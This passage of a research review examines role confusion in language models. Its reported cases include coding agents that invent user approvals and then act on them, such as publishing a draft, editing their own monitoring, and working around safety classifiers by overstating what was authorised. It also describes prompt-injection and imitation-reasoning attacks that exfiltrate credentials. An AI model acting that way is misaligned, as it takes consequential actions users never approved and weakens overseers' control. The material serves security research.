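Success would rise smoothly with CoTness and cover nearly the whole reported range just because the mixture of styles changes from group to group. In Mogford's replication, CoTness did lose its predictive power when the comparison stayed within one style. The gradient confirms that style moves CoTness and compliance together, which the twins had already shown, but it adds little evidence that CoTness leads to compliance.

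### Absurd justifications

The researchers also kept the style of each text but replaced its justification with one based on a fact plainly irrelevant to whether the request was safe. These absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. The difference is no larger than the variation among the paper's own figures for the standard texts, which range from 60% to 63%.

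Making the argument absurd lowered the success rate by about three percentage points, while changing its style lowered it by 51. This is hard to explain as persuasion, since the absurd version should have worked much less well if the model were evaluating the argument. The results fit the view that the model treats the text as a conclusion it has already reached, and so relies on it as it would on its own reasoning.

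The experiment does not include absurd justifications in plain style, so it cannot rule out that the models are insensitive to the quality of any justification, whatever its apparent source. Adding that test might not rule this out either, because plausible justifications in plain style succeed only 10% of the time, which leaves little room for absurd ones to do worse.

### The cost of distrusting reasoning

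These results describe models from late 2025. In the essay, last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist such text. In their view, the models seem to have learnt to distrust text that resembles reasoning, rather than to perceive roles better, and may remark that a passage doesn't sound like their own thinking. The essay gives no success rates for these newer models, and outsiders cannot probe their hidden states, so this explanation rests on what the models write.

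If this explanation is right, the defence still relies on the text's style rather than its tag, so the model also treats its real reasoning as suspect.

Ye and colleagues see three drawbacks. Attackers can keep trying variations until one escapes suspicion. The model has to use some of its capacity to judge whether its own reasoning is legitimate. And the reasoning becomes a less reliable record of why the model acted, which they regard as a safety problem in its own right.

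Developers read a model's chain of thought to find out why it did something and to catch bad intentions early. This works only as far as the model acts on what it has written. Suppose an agent reasons that it should ask the user before deleting a folder, then discounts that conclusion because it might have been planted, and deletes the folder. Someone reading the log would find a sound decision that had no effect on the action.

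The chain of thought is an imperfect record of a model's reasoning, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge by citing earlier research on whether stated reasoning is faithful. Some willingness to doubt an earlier step is also useful, because it lets a model correct its mistakes. How serious the worry is depends on how often models reject reasoning that is their own, and on what cues they use to decide.

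### Whether models notice altered histories

Studies of prefilling provide some evidence on both points. In prefilling, someone writes part of a model's turn and the model continues from there. Safety researchers often do this to see how a model behaves in unusual situations. Prefilling reverses the imitation experiments, because the text is tagged as the model's own but someone else inserted it. The tag is the same either way, so the model has to rely on something else to detect the insertion.

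Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to make harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text favouring one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its previous content, and checked whether its final answer followed the inserted text or returned to its usual preference.

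When the inserted text argued against Claude Opus 4.5's preference, the model detected it in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, with no false alarms on unaltered conversations. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions into reasoning. That figure may not apply to its real chain of thought. For closed models that don't let outsiders write there, the researchers used an imitation reasoning block in the visible reply. Warning models about possible insertions increased detection, but it also made them suspect more unaltered text.

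In one test, which closely resembles destyling, a different model reworded the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7 for Opus 4.5. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a detection rate of 20% would become about 54%.) The factor was 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but rewording made no detectable difference for Gemini 3 Flash. For the Claude models, style is a major cue to whether a passage is theirs, as Ye and colleagues' account would predict.

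However, whether a model went back to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed its preference, and style had almost no effect. When the text was inserted at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of trials. When the text was in an earlier turn, the model returned to its own preference without reporting anything foreign, also in 28% of trials.

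This complicates the idea that a model obeys a passage because it takes the passage for its own. A text may still influence the answer even when the model identifies it as foreign. The comparison is loose, though, because a model's answer to a question about authorship is not the same as CoTness, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues did not examine hidden states.

Models also rarely mention an alteration unless someone asks. In a further test with 14 models, the researchers replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked the model to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement, and they seldom did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), likewise found that models' ability to notice alterations was inconsistent and shallow, and that they rarely showed it unprompted.

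The clearest case of a model wrongly distrusting its own text comes from transcripts of software repairs. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 whether it had produced the assistant turns, it nearly always said no, and it denied producing most of its own successful repairs. Some other models were more likely to claim successful work than failures, whoever had done it. Hidden formatting marks left by the testing software also changed the answers. These results show that a capable model can reject its own words on poor evidence. They don't show that Opus 4.6 disregards its reasoning while it is working, because it was answering a direct question about finished work.

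A model might avoid mistaking outside text for its own reasoning if it had some trace of having produced a passage, separate from how the passage reads. Someone who copies the model's writing style cannot supply the internal states that led the model to write something. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, from Anthropic, reports that some models can use their earlier intentions to distinguish their own outputs from inserted ones.

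In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found no sign of such an advantage in four open models, including gpt-oss-120b. They altered half of the reasoning texts and told the models that the text might have been changed. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. When the models were not warned about possible changes, their accuracy was at chance.

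The models were also about as good at noticing changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. When asked to find a step that someone had altered, they located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of exam questions, but a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models can spot something odd in a line of reasoning but don't recognise the reasoning as theirs. The researchers could not test the leading closed models, whose interfaces don't let outsiders edit the chain of thought.

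## Commands in a web page that claim to come from the user

The most familiar prompt injections are commands planted in a web page, with no imitation reasoning. If role confusion explains why agents obey these commands, a command's Userness should predict whether the attack succeeds. Ye and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b.

Ye and colleagues could not use destyling here. It works on imitation reasoning because a model writes its reasoning in a fairly uniform way. Users have no common style to remove, since one might type three words in lower case and another might paste in four formal paragraphs. In their essay, they call the lack of a common style a half-truth, because certain conversational phrases did make a command seem more like the user's and succeed more often. Rewording the command would also have made the result harder to interpret, since a new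 wording might succeed only because the model failed to recognise a familiar attack.

### One command in 212 framings

The researchers kept the command fixed and changed the text around it. They wrote 212 framings that state a source for the command, imply one, or give none. The simplest kind puts a short label naming the user before the command.

| Kind of framing | Number | What surrounds the command |
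|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 73 | Words that say who or what the text comes from |
| Borrowed chat format | 42 | Message headers from the formats of 14 other models, for user, assistant and tool messages |
| Format variant | 67 | Similar headers with altered capitals or spacing, or with parts missing |
| Control | 30 | Unrelated text or page code that indicates no role |

A header copied from another model's format has no special status for gpt-oss-20b, whose vocabulary reserves different markers. If the header has any effect, it works as a claim about where the text came from, much like a statement in plain English.

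The agent could run commands on a computer, and its workspace contained a hidden file of fake credentials. The user asked it to summarize a web page in two or three sentences. The page was one of ten Wikipedia articles, into which the researchers had inserted the framed command to send the credentials to an outside server. The attack succeeded if the agent sent them. For each trial, the researchers drew a framing and an article at random, and the same pair could be drawn more than once.

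The researchers measured Userness at the middle layer and averaged it over only the command's tokens, leaving out the framing and the rest of the page. If they had included the framing, a label naming the user might have raised the average just because the label itself looked like the start of a user's message. Because the scored words are always the same, a difference between two trials has to come from the effect of earlier text on the command's hidden states.

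This choice misses the effect of any framing text that follows the command. A token's hidden state reflects only what comes before it, so later text cannot change the command's Userness, though it can still change what the agent does.

### Userness and success

Framings that said the command came from a user made up 24% of the 212 tested (about 51), but all of the top 5% by Userness. Of the five lowest-scoring framings, four presented the command as tool data and one as the assistant's words. The probe was trained only on real tags, so merely claiming that a command comes from the user moves its hidden states in the same direction as a real user tag does.

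The ranking shows that claiming to be the user raises Userness more than other claims do. It doesn't show that the claim has the same effect as a real tag, so it doesn't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that, inside the model, "the claim is the tag".

The researchers then grouped the trials by Userness, which they measured from the input alone, as in the test of imitation reasoning. The attack's success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

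The rise in attack success with Userness has the same weakness as the one for imitation reasoning, because it pools different kinds of text. Framings that declare a user have higher Userness, but they might be better attacks for some unrelated reason. The researchers therefore looked at these framings separately and found that success still rose with Userness. They also fitted a regression to the results.

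### What the declared role leaves unexplained

A logistic regression estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. Here the outcome is a successful attack, and the factors are the command's Userness and the role that the framing declares. If *p* is the probability of success, the fitted formula is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 × *U* − 0.64 × *T*,

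where ln is the natural logarithm, *U* is 1 for a framing that declares a user and 0 otherwise, and *T* is 1 for a framing that declares a tool and 0 otherwise. A framing that declares the assistant has zero for both and serves as the baseline.

Userness is expressed here as a probability between 0 and 1, as in the probe's definition. A percentage scale would make no sense, because a rise of one percentage point would then multiply the odds of success by *e*<sup>6.01</sup>, or about 400.

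If a framing declares a user and gives the command a Userness of 0.1, the right-hand side is −2.16 + 0.60 + 0.84 = −0.72. The odds are then *e*<sup>−0.72</sup>, or about 0.49, and the probability is 0.49 / 1.49, or about 33%. If another framing that declares a user gives the same command a Userness of 0.6, the sum is −2.16 + 3.61 + 0.84 = 2.29, the odds are about 9.9, and the probability is about 91%. The other values below are calculated the same way.

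| Role the framing declares | Userness 0.1 | Userness 0.3 | Userness 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 33% | 62% | 91% |
| Assistant | 17% | 41% | 81% |
| Tool | 10% | 27% | 69% |

Within each row, the declared role is the same and only Userness varies, yet the predicted success rate changes by 58 to 64 percentage points. The relationship between Userness and success rate therefore cannot be explained entirely by a higher average success rate for framings that claim to come from the user.

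The coefficient of 6.01 has a standard error of 1.30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 8.6. The relationship is clearly positive, but a rise of 0.1 in Userness could multiply the odds of success by anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4.

The percentages in the table are points on a fitted curve, not observed rates. Commands in the group with the highest Userness succeeded 70% of the time. For commands that claim to come from the user, the formula gives that rate at a Userness of about 0.36, so either few commands scored as high as 0.6 or the curve is too steep at the top. Commands in the lowest group succeeded only 2% of the time, but the formula can't give less than about 6%.

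The declared role has some influence of its own. At equal Userness, declaring a user instead of a tool multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>1.48</sup>, or about 4.4, as much as raising Userness by 0.25. The evidence for these two terms is weaker than for Userness (p = 0.025 and 0.043), but both terms would be close to zero if Userness captured everything about a declaration that influences the agent. One possible reason is that a linear probe at a single layer measures the model's internal role signal imperfectly, so the declaration accounts for some of what the probe misses. Another is that a declaration also affects the agent in ways unrelated to the role signal.

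The paper describes the regression as controlling for the template variant, but its terms distinguish only the declared roles, so it also leaves many other differences between framings uncontrolled. Two framings that both declare a user may differ in how sharply they separate the command from the surrounding article. A command that stands out might have higher Userness and also be harder for the agent to overlook, without one causing the other. Testing for a cause requires changing the hidden states while keeping the text the same.

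### Why the gradient is not a forecast

The experiment had less variety than one would expect from 1,000 trials. If each of the 2,120 possible pairs of framing and article was equally likely, the trials would include about 800 different pairs, with each framing appearing about five times and each article about 100 times. Trials that share a framing are not independent, since a framing that works once will probably work again.

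The researchers clustered the standard errors by framing, so five trials of one framing did not count as five separate pieces of evidence. They did not cluster by article. If one of the ten articles happened to make the agent more obedient, that would affect about a tenth of the results.

All the trials also used one model, one command and one task. The model, gpt-oss-20b, was a practical choice because a gradient would be hard to detect in a model that almost never obeys planted commands. In an earlier experiment, Ye and colleagues planted ordinary commands, with no imitation reasoning, in 100 Wikipedia pages. The commands succeeded in 26% of trials with gpt-oss-20b and in 0 to 2% with the other models.

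The low rates in the other models are evidence against a simple rule that high Userness leads to obedience. User-style text in tool tags still had a Userness above 75% in all four models that the researchers probed. If planted commands also register as the user's in the resistant models, those models must be refusing for some other reason, such as recognising a familiar attack. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' argument that current defences depend on such recognition. Userness could therefore predict obedience well in a weakly defended model but poorly in a strongly defended one.

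The earlier experiment allows a rough check on whether the regression applies to other settings. In the version with imitation reasoning, the planted commands averaged 51% Userness. The reasoning came after the commands and could not have affected that score, so the same commands without it should have scored about the same. At 51% Userness, the formula gives a success rate of at least 57%, whichever role a framing declares, but the commands without imitation reasoning succeeded 26% of the time.

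The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. In the earlier one, the wording of the command varied, and the user's request warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. A warning might make an agent more cautious without changing which source it assigns to the command. In that case, commands with the same Userness would succeed at different rates depending on what the user had said beforehand, and a developer could not apply one agent's formula to another.

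Even within the 1,000 trials, a group's success rate is a weak predictor of whether a single planted command will work. The agent obeys 70% of the commands in the group with the highest Userness, so guessing that it will obey any one of them is wrong 30% of the time. In a group where about half the attacks succeed, a guess is about as accurate as a coin toss.

A success rate of 70% could also arise in different ways. Every framing in the group might succeed in 70% of attempts because the model's output is partly random. Or 70% of the framings might always succeed and the rest never, in which case something other than Userness determines the outcome within the group. Running each framing-article pair many times would distinguish these possibilities.

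The researchers also tested the regression only on the trials they used to fit it, so some of its fit may reflect peculiarities of those framings. A proper test of prediction would fit the regression to some of the framings and use it to predict the results for the rest, preferably with new articles and a different command. The gradient is good evidence that Userness and obedience are associated in this setting, but it doesn't show how accurately Userness predicts what an agent will do with a new page.

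### Agents that write their own permission

A model could also mistake the source of an instruction when no attacker is involved. People use the user role to approve consequential actions, such as publishing a website or deleting data. In their essay, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Anthropic's Claude writes text in its own turn that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. An agent that does this can approve an action that a person was supposed to approve.

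In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) gives a first-hand account of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five typos. It then wrote a message saying that the typos were intentional and that the article should go live, and it published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that Dwyer had written the message. In another case, the agent asked whether to repeat an incomplete flight search, then answered in the user's voice, declining and adding that the user would check the missing routes by hand.

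Dwyer had been running coding agents with their permission checks turned off, so the agent could act on the approval it had invented without asking for confirmation. That explains how the mistake could do damage, but not why the agent attributed its own words to someone else.

A follow-up, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects similar cases from other people. In one, Claude told itself to shut down a rented server and then said the user had given the instruction. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and treated its own question as approval.

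Young reported the same behaviour on LessWrong. While Claude Code was monitoring training runs in a loop, it sometimes wrote itself a message labelled as coming from a human, then followed it. Some of these messages were requests to change how it monitored the runs, and it made the changes. Young and a colleague saw this with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A reply to Young's post describes a case that ended differently. Claude had offered to commit some work, and a detailed acceptance appeared. The user stopped the agent and said they had not typed it. Claude then agreed that the message only seemed to come from the user and said it would disregard it. This is weak evidence that the model could identify the source, because the user had just told it the answer. Claude's insistence to Dwyer is also limited evidence of which role its hidden states registered when it acted.

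These incidents can have two causes, only one of which is role confusion. The software around the model might put the agent's own text, or some automatic message, into a user tag. The model would then be reading the tag correctly, and the software would be at fault. In role confusion, the text stays in the assistant's turn with the correct tag, but the model treats it as the user's anyway.

Dwyer at first thought the software was labelling internal messages as the user's. After the article drew wide attention, Dwyer added that readers had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, and that these seemed to occur when a conversation was close to the maximum length the model could handle. A fault in one company's software would therefore explain less of the problem, though different products can have similar bugs.

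At least one incident involved both kinds of fault. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a bug report from May 2026 on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent running on Opus 4.7 that offered its user several options. A message choosing one of them then appeared, with a date and time, and the agent responded to it, although the user had chosen nothing.

Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor sometimes added a request to continue after a complete reply, so the model was responding to text the software had actually sent. The model also repeated the labels Cursor used to mark user messages, which could make its output look like a message from the user. The staff later said updates had made the unwanted requests much less common, but they were still tracking the invented messages.

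Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code show a similar division. In one release, Anthropic fixed a labelling error that caused the software to treat messages from scheduled tasks and other automatic triggers as keyboard input, which allowed them to approve a pending action. In another, it changed background task notifications to state that no human input has occurred. Anthropic said this was to stop the agent from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) places this change in version 2.1.205, released in July.

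The second fix, like many of the 212 framings, relies on an explicit statement about the source of a message. It may well help, since gpt-oss-20b responded to such statements. But it adds another cue for the model to weigh and doesn't ensure that the model gives authority only to text in a real user tag.

None of these accounts includes measurements of hidden states, so the link to role confusion is an inference from behaviour. Role confusion also does not explain why the agent first wrote a message in the user's voice, though it might explain why the agent then obeyed it.

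The accounts don't show how common the problem is either, since people are most likely to notice an invented approval when it leads to something they didn't want. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, which could include invented user messages. Anthropic also found, through internal monitoring, rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Exaggerating a real permission differs from inventing a message, but in both cases the agent acts on authority the user never gave.

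## Early position in the text and the system role

Models can use a text's position to infer its role instead of relying on the role tag, just as they can use writing style or plain claims about the speaker. Position matters most for the system role because software nearly always puts system text first. A model that has learnt to treat early text as the developer's instructions will handle ordinary inputs correctly without using the tag. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in models they had fine-tuned, and Ye and colleagues later found signs of it inside a model they had not modified.

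### What fine-tuned models learn instead of the tag

Wang and colleagues wanted a model to treat all system text as instructions and all user text as material to work on. Their training examples contained no attacks, so the model could not pass later tests by recognising hostile wording. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user's text could be read as either material or a request. In one example, the task was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's text was a question about what would happen if humans could live forever, and the correct output was "Hypothetical". The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 such examples covering 50 tasks.

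The resulting model was tested on attacks collected from online games in which players try to make a password-guarding model grant access or reveal its instructions. It resisted far more attacks than before but failed some easy ones. When the user's text included a request to check the grammar of the phrase that grants access, the model printed the phrase. Grammar checking was similar to the tasks that system messages had set in training.

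The researchers suspected the model was identifying instructions by task type, so they swapped the system and user text in their validation examples. If the model had relied on the tags, its output should have changed, but it stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that ignored the user's text, raised resistance to one group of attacks from 33% to 96%.

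The earlier tests used system messages that contained only the key instruction, but real ones often open with general remarks about being a helpful assistant. Adding such remarks before the key instruction made the improved model much easier to attack, while adding them after it did much less harm.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a simpler test. The model had to say whether the user's text contained a password, but that text was written to make the model begin its answer with a different word. Accuracy was 100% with no added text and fell below 50% after the first insertion. Blank filler also weakened the key instruction, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position.

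The researchers concluded that the model gave special authority to the text nearest the start and treated everything after it alike. If a general remark came first, the model gave the key instruction no more authority than the user's text. They suggest that models are already good at marking the first few tokens of any text, while role markers are rare in pretraining data and leave a weaker signal.

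### A gap in the position numbers

Swapped examples fix one shortcut, and examples with opening remarks can reduce the other, but Wang and colleagues expected further shortcuts to appear. They therefore tried to strengthen the difference between roles at every token by adding a gap between the position numbers of the system and user messages. If the last system token is number 8, the user's message normally starts at 9, but with a gap of 512 it starts at 521. The order within each message stays the same, and an attacker cannot remove the gap because the software assigns the numbers.

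The table shows the share of attacks that Llama 3 8B handled correctly.

| Attack set | Before fine-tuning | Original examples | Original examples with gap | Swapped examples added, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

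The gap helped on three of the four sets, but swapped examples helped more on the two hardest. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap raised the extraction score from 70% to 92% and the hijacking score from 37% to 50%. Wang and colleagues report that, once the training data included swapped examples, the gap consistently reduced the position shortcut more than the alternatives did. The gap only slightly reduced performance on harmless inputs, where Llama's accuracy at checking passwords was 96 or 97%, depending on the gap, compared with 98% for ordinary fine-tuning.

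A fixed gap could teach a model a new shortcut. If system messages in training are short, the model could learn that position numbers above 512 mean user text, and then misread the end of a long system message. Injecting forged message markers is an obvious attack, but Edelman and colleagues point out that studies of this and related remedies did not test it.

### Systemness near the start of the text

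Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning may have created the position shortcut, since the key instruction came first in all their original examples. Ye and colleagues used their role probe to look for the shortcut in gpt-oss-20b as OpenAI released it. The probe's training data matched positions across tags, so the probe should not have learned to associate early tokens with the system role.

Researchers took 200 conversations, removed the tags and shuffled the turns. At token 100 they inserted the model's default system message with its correct tag. If the tag determined Systemness, the score should have jumped at that point.

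The earliest untagged text, a fragment of someone's chat, approached 100% Systemness, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system message averaged about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Systemness also fell quickly when the system message was in its usual place at the start.

Ye and colleagues conclude that position outweighs the tag for the system role, as style does for the other roles. However, the probe had passed its test on neutral passages of 1,024 tokens, so the system tag must still have a detectable effect hundreds of tokens later, at least when the input contains only one passage in one tag.

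The format of gpt-oss may also explain the 5%. In OpenAI's guide to the format, the system message is a nearly fixed header giving the model's identity, the date and settings such as reasoning effort. It comes first in every example that includes one. What most people call the system prompt goes into a separate developer message, which ranks just below the system message. The model has probably seen few system messages in the middle of a conversation, so the score may be low because that position was unfamiliar. The probe's five roles also did not include the developer role, so the result does not show how the model registers a developer's own rules.

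The experiment covers only this model, which separates the roles unusually well. Ye and colleagues leave other models to future work because developers train on system messages in very different ways.

### Why long system prompts might lose force

If Systemness falls with position in other models too, a long system prompt would lose authority towards its end. The model would treat a rule in the first line as the developer's, but might treat a rule 800 tokens later as ordinary text that a user could overrule. Ye and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

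The rival explanation is that attention to the system prompt weakens. Attention is the step in each layer where a token draws information from earlier tokens, in shares that add up to one. *SysBench* (2024), a test of how well models follow system messages over five turns, found that the system message's share fell as the conversation went on. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a smaller share than GLM-4-9B for the first three turns and a larger share afterwards, and the two models' ranking on following system messages reversed at the same point. Retagging the system message as user text barely changed its share of attention.

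A falling share of attention does not by itself show that the model is ignoring the system message. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token system message would get half of it in a 400-token input and a tenth in a 2,000-token one. *SysBench* varied the number of turns rather than the length of the system message, so it is only indirect evidence about long prompts.

A rule at the end of a long system prompt is far from the start but close to the user's message, so it should be weak if early position confers authority and strong if attention fades with distance. Wang and colleagues came close to testing this by inserting remarks before or after the key instruction. Remarks placed before it moved it away from the start but no further from the user's message, and these did the most harm. Remarks placed after it moved it further from the user's message but not from the start, and did less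 harm. This favours the position explanation, though only in models that may have learnt the shortcut during fine-tuning. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same model.

### When later text wins

Early text does not have more authority in every model. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied each instruction's position, role and label while keeping its wording the same. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72 to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

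The next table covers conflicts between separate messages. It includes only replies that followed one of the competing instructions, and the ranges span models and reasoning settings.

| Model family | Later line wins, neither in the system message | Developer's line wins when placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Gpt-oss, the family in which Ye and colleagues measured Systemness, was the only one in which a developer's line at the start usually prevailed. Even there, the rate for gpt-oss-20b falls from 63% to 35% if the total includes replies that took no action.

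The same study also provides evidence that a late tag can affect behaviour. When the developer's line came last in the input, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time if it was in a real developer message, but only 54 to 63% of the time if it appeared as labelled text in a user message. This finding and the probe result can both be true, because these inputs were short and the probe measured the system role, not the developer role.

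Position can also influence a model without giving the text more authority. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B wrong advice on questions it almost always answered correctly. Moving the advice from the end of the system message to the start of the user message changed its role but not its position relative to the question, and altered the error rate by only a few points. A bare wrong answer caused more errors just before the model replied (21.7%) than in the system message (10.9%). With a false argument attached, the advice caused the most errors before the question (67.2%) and the fewest after the answer options (40.4%), a reversal that a general preference for early text would not produce.

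### Predicting which instruction wins

Ye and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict what gpt-oss-20b does when system and user instructions conflict. They used 160 prompts based on the formatting conflicts of Geng and colleagues, and measured the ratio of Systemness to Userness before the model replied. The ratio predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's, with an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC was 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the activations, and 0.52 for a control with shuffled outcomes.

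An AUROC of 0.74 is well above chance but too low to predict individual replies. If the scores for the two outcomes follow bell curves of equal width and the outcomes are equally common, the best cut-off would classify about 68% of conflicts correctly. With only 160 prompts, the true AUROC could plausibly be between about 0.66 and 0.82.

The comparison also lacks an important baseline. Geng and colleagues had shown that models prefer some formatting rules to others regardless of rank, so the content of the two rules may predict which one wins without any measure of role. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline. For gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that knew only which rules conflicted, which side had which rule and how each side phrased its demand reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes,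 so guessing gives 0.5). The conflicts were different, but the result shows how well a predictor can do without looking inside the model.

### Reading the outcome directly

Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. The share of cases in which a model followed the system's rule ranged from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%. To isolate the effect of the system role, the researchers compared each model's rate with how often it followed the first rule when both were in a single user message. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 29 percentage points lower with the system role, a result they describe as an anti-hierarchy tendency.

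This comparison changes the number of messages as well as the role. In the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, putting two rules in separate messages instead of the same message reduced the first rule's share by 20 to 61 points. Message boundaries alone might therefore explain the drop in Llama.

The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the outcome from hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 at the last token before the reply, compared with 0.80 for a baseline that used only the prompt's design. The best results for Qwen2.5-7B (0.951) and gpt-oss-20b (0.930) came from tokens the models had already generated. The Qwen result comes from the last token of the reply, so it is not a forecast and may partly reflect what the model had written.

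These figures are much higher than Ye and colleagues' 0.74, but the classifiers' task was easier because they were trained on thousands of examples of conflicts that either the system or the user had won, whereas the role probe was trained without any. The classifiers also predict the outcome, not the role that each instruction registers as. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say high accuracy is expected, because a model that sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user must represent the difference somewhere.

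The classifiers may not be detecting a general signal of who has authority. When the researchers trained a classifier on one category of rule and tested it on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. When they trained and tested within the same category, the averages were 0.68 and 0.65.

For Llama-3.1-8B, they also tried steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's hidden states without changing the text. They trained a separate classifier on each of four conflicts and averaged the directions these classifiers used. Adding this average at layer 12 raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system's rule from 13.2% to 53.0%. However, two of the eight arrangements hardly changed, and the automatic checker counted some future-tense replies as following a rule to use the present tense. The direction that best separated the outcomes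 raised the share to only 15.6%, so how well a direction predicted behaviour was a poor guide to how much it changed behaviour.

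## Tests of whether the measured role signal causes obedience

CoTness and Userness rise along with attack success, which has two possible explanations. The style or framing of a text may change the role that the model registers for it, and that role may cause the model to obey. Alternatively, style or framing may affect obedience by a separate route and shift the role signal as a side effect. Mogford compares the signal in the second case to a thermometer, which measures a fever accurately but can be cooled without lowering the fever.

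Whether the role signal causes obedience matters for defence. If it does, correcting the signal inside the model should stop an attack. If the signal only accompanies the real cause, the same correction would change the probe's reading but leave the agent just as vulnerable.

To tell the two arrangements apart, researchers have kept the text fixed, changed the hidden states and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too.

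### Two causal claims

The dispute concerns two easily confused claims. The broader claim is that role confusion causes obedience, meaning that the model somehow represents who is speaking and treats a command as authoritative on that basis. The narrower claim is that the model uses the specific direction that a role probe finds. If it does, moving a hidden state along this direction should change what the model does.

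A model's internal representation of the speaker's role can cause obedience even if the signal a probe measures does not. Suppose a model stores the role in one number, A, which affects whether later layers produce an obedient response. A tag that changes A also changes another number, B, which no later layer uses. A probe trained to tell tags apart might rely on B, because B varies with the tag as reliably as A does. The probe's readings would be accurate and would predict obedience, but changing B would change only the readings.

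Charles Ye (charlescye on LessWrong), the author who replied to Mogford, defends only the broader claim. Ye reports that the paper's team got good results from steering at first, but then found that the results were not robust and did not test much further.

### Steering without a working control

After reproducing the direction of the paper's main effects on gpt-oss-20b, Mogford tested the narrower claim that the measured role signal causes obedience. Each of 16 harmful requests was paired with styled and destyled versions of imitation reasoning. Mogford steered along the probe's reasoning direction at two places, the point in the layer where the probe takes its reading and the residual stream (the hidden state that each layer passes to the next). A judge model scored the replies, and its verdicts matched Mogford's on all 20 cases checked by hand.

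Steering changed CoTness but barely changed behaviour. When steering had brought the styled and destyled texts to a CoTness of about 0.93, the styled texts still succeeded on 12 of the 16 requests and the destyled texts on 4. Steering along the user direction also changed CoTness without affecting success, and steering along a random direction changed neither.

This flat result would be good evidence that the model does not act on CoTness only if the set-up could have revealed an effect. Mogford therefore added a positive control, an intervention that should have an effect. It used the difference between the hidden states of successful attacks and those of attacks the model had refused.

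| Text | Direction of steering | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destyled, mostly refused | Towards compliance | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Styled, mostly successful | Towards refusal | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Steering towards compliance produced one success fewer, and steering towards refusal produced two fewer. Across all runs, the correlation between position along this direction and the success rate was about 0.04. Since steering had almost no effect even along a direction chosen for its link to compliance, the lack of effect for CoTness could mean that the method was too weak. Mogford withdrew the conclusion that the role signal did not cause obedience.

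The positive control may also have been a poor one. Most successes came from styled texts and most refusals from destyled texts, so the difference between them was probably largely one of style. The control would then have resembled the intervention it was supposed to check. A commenter who was also replicating the paper warned that steering can mislead if the researcher steers too weakly or derives the vector from badly chosen examples.

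### Replacing the hidden states

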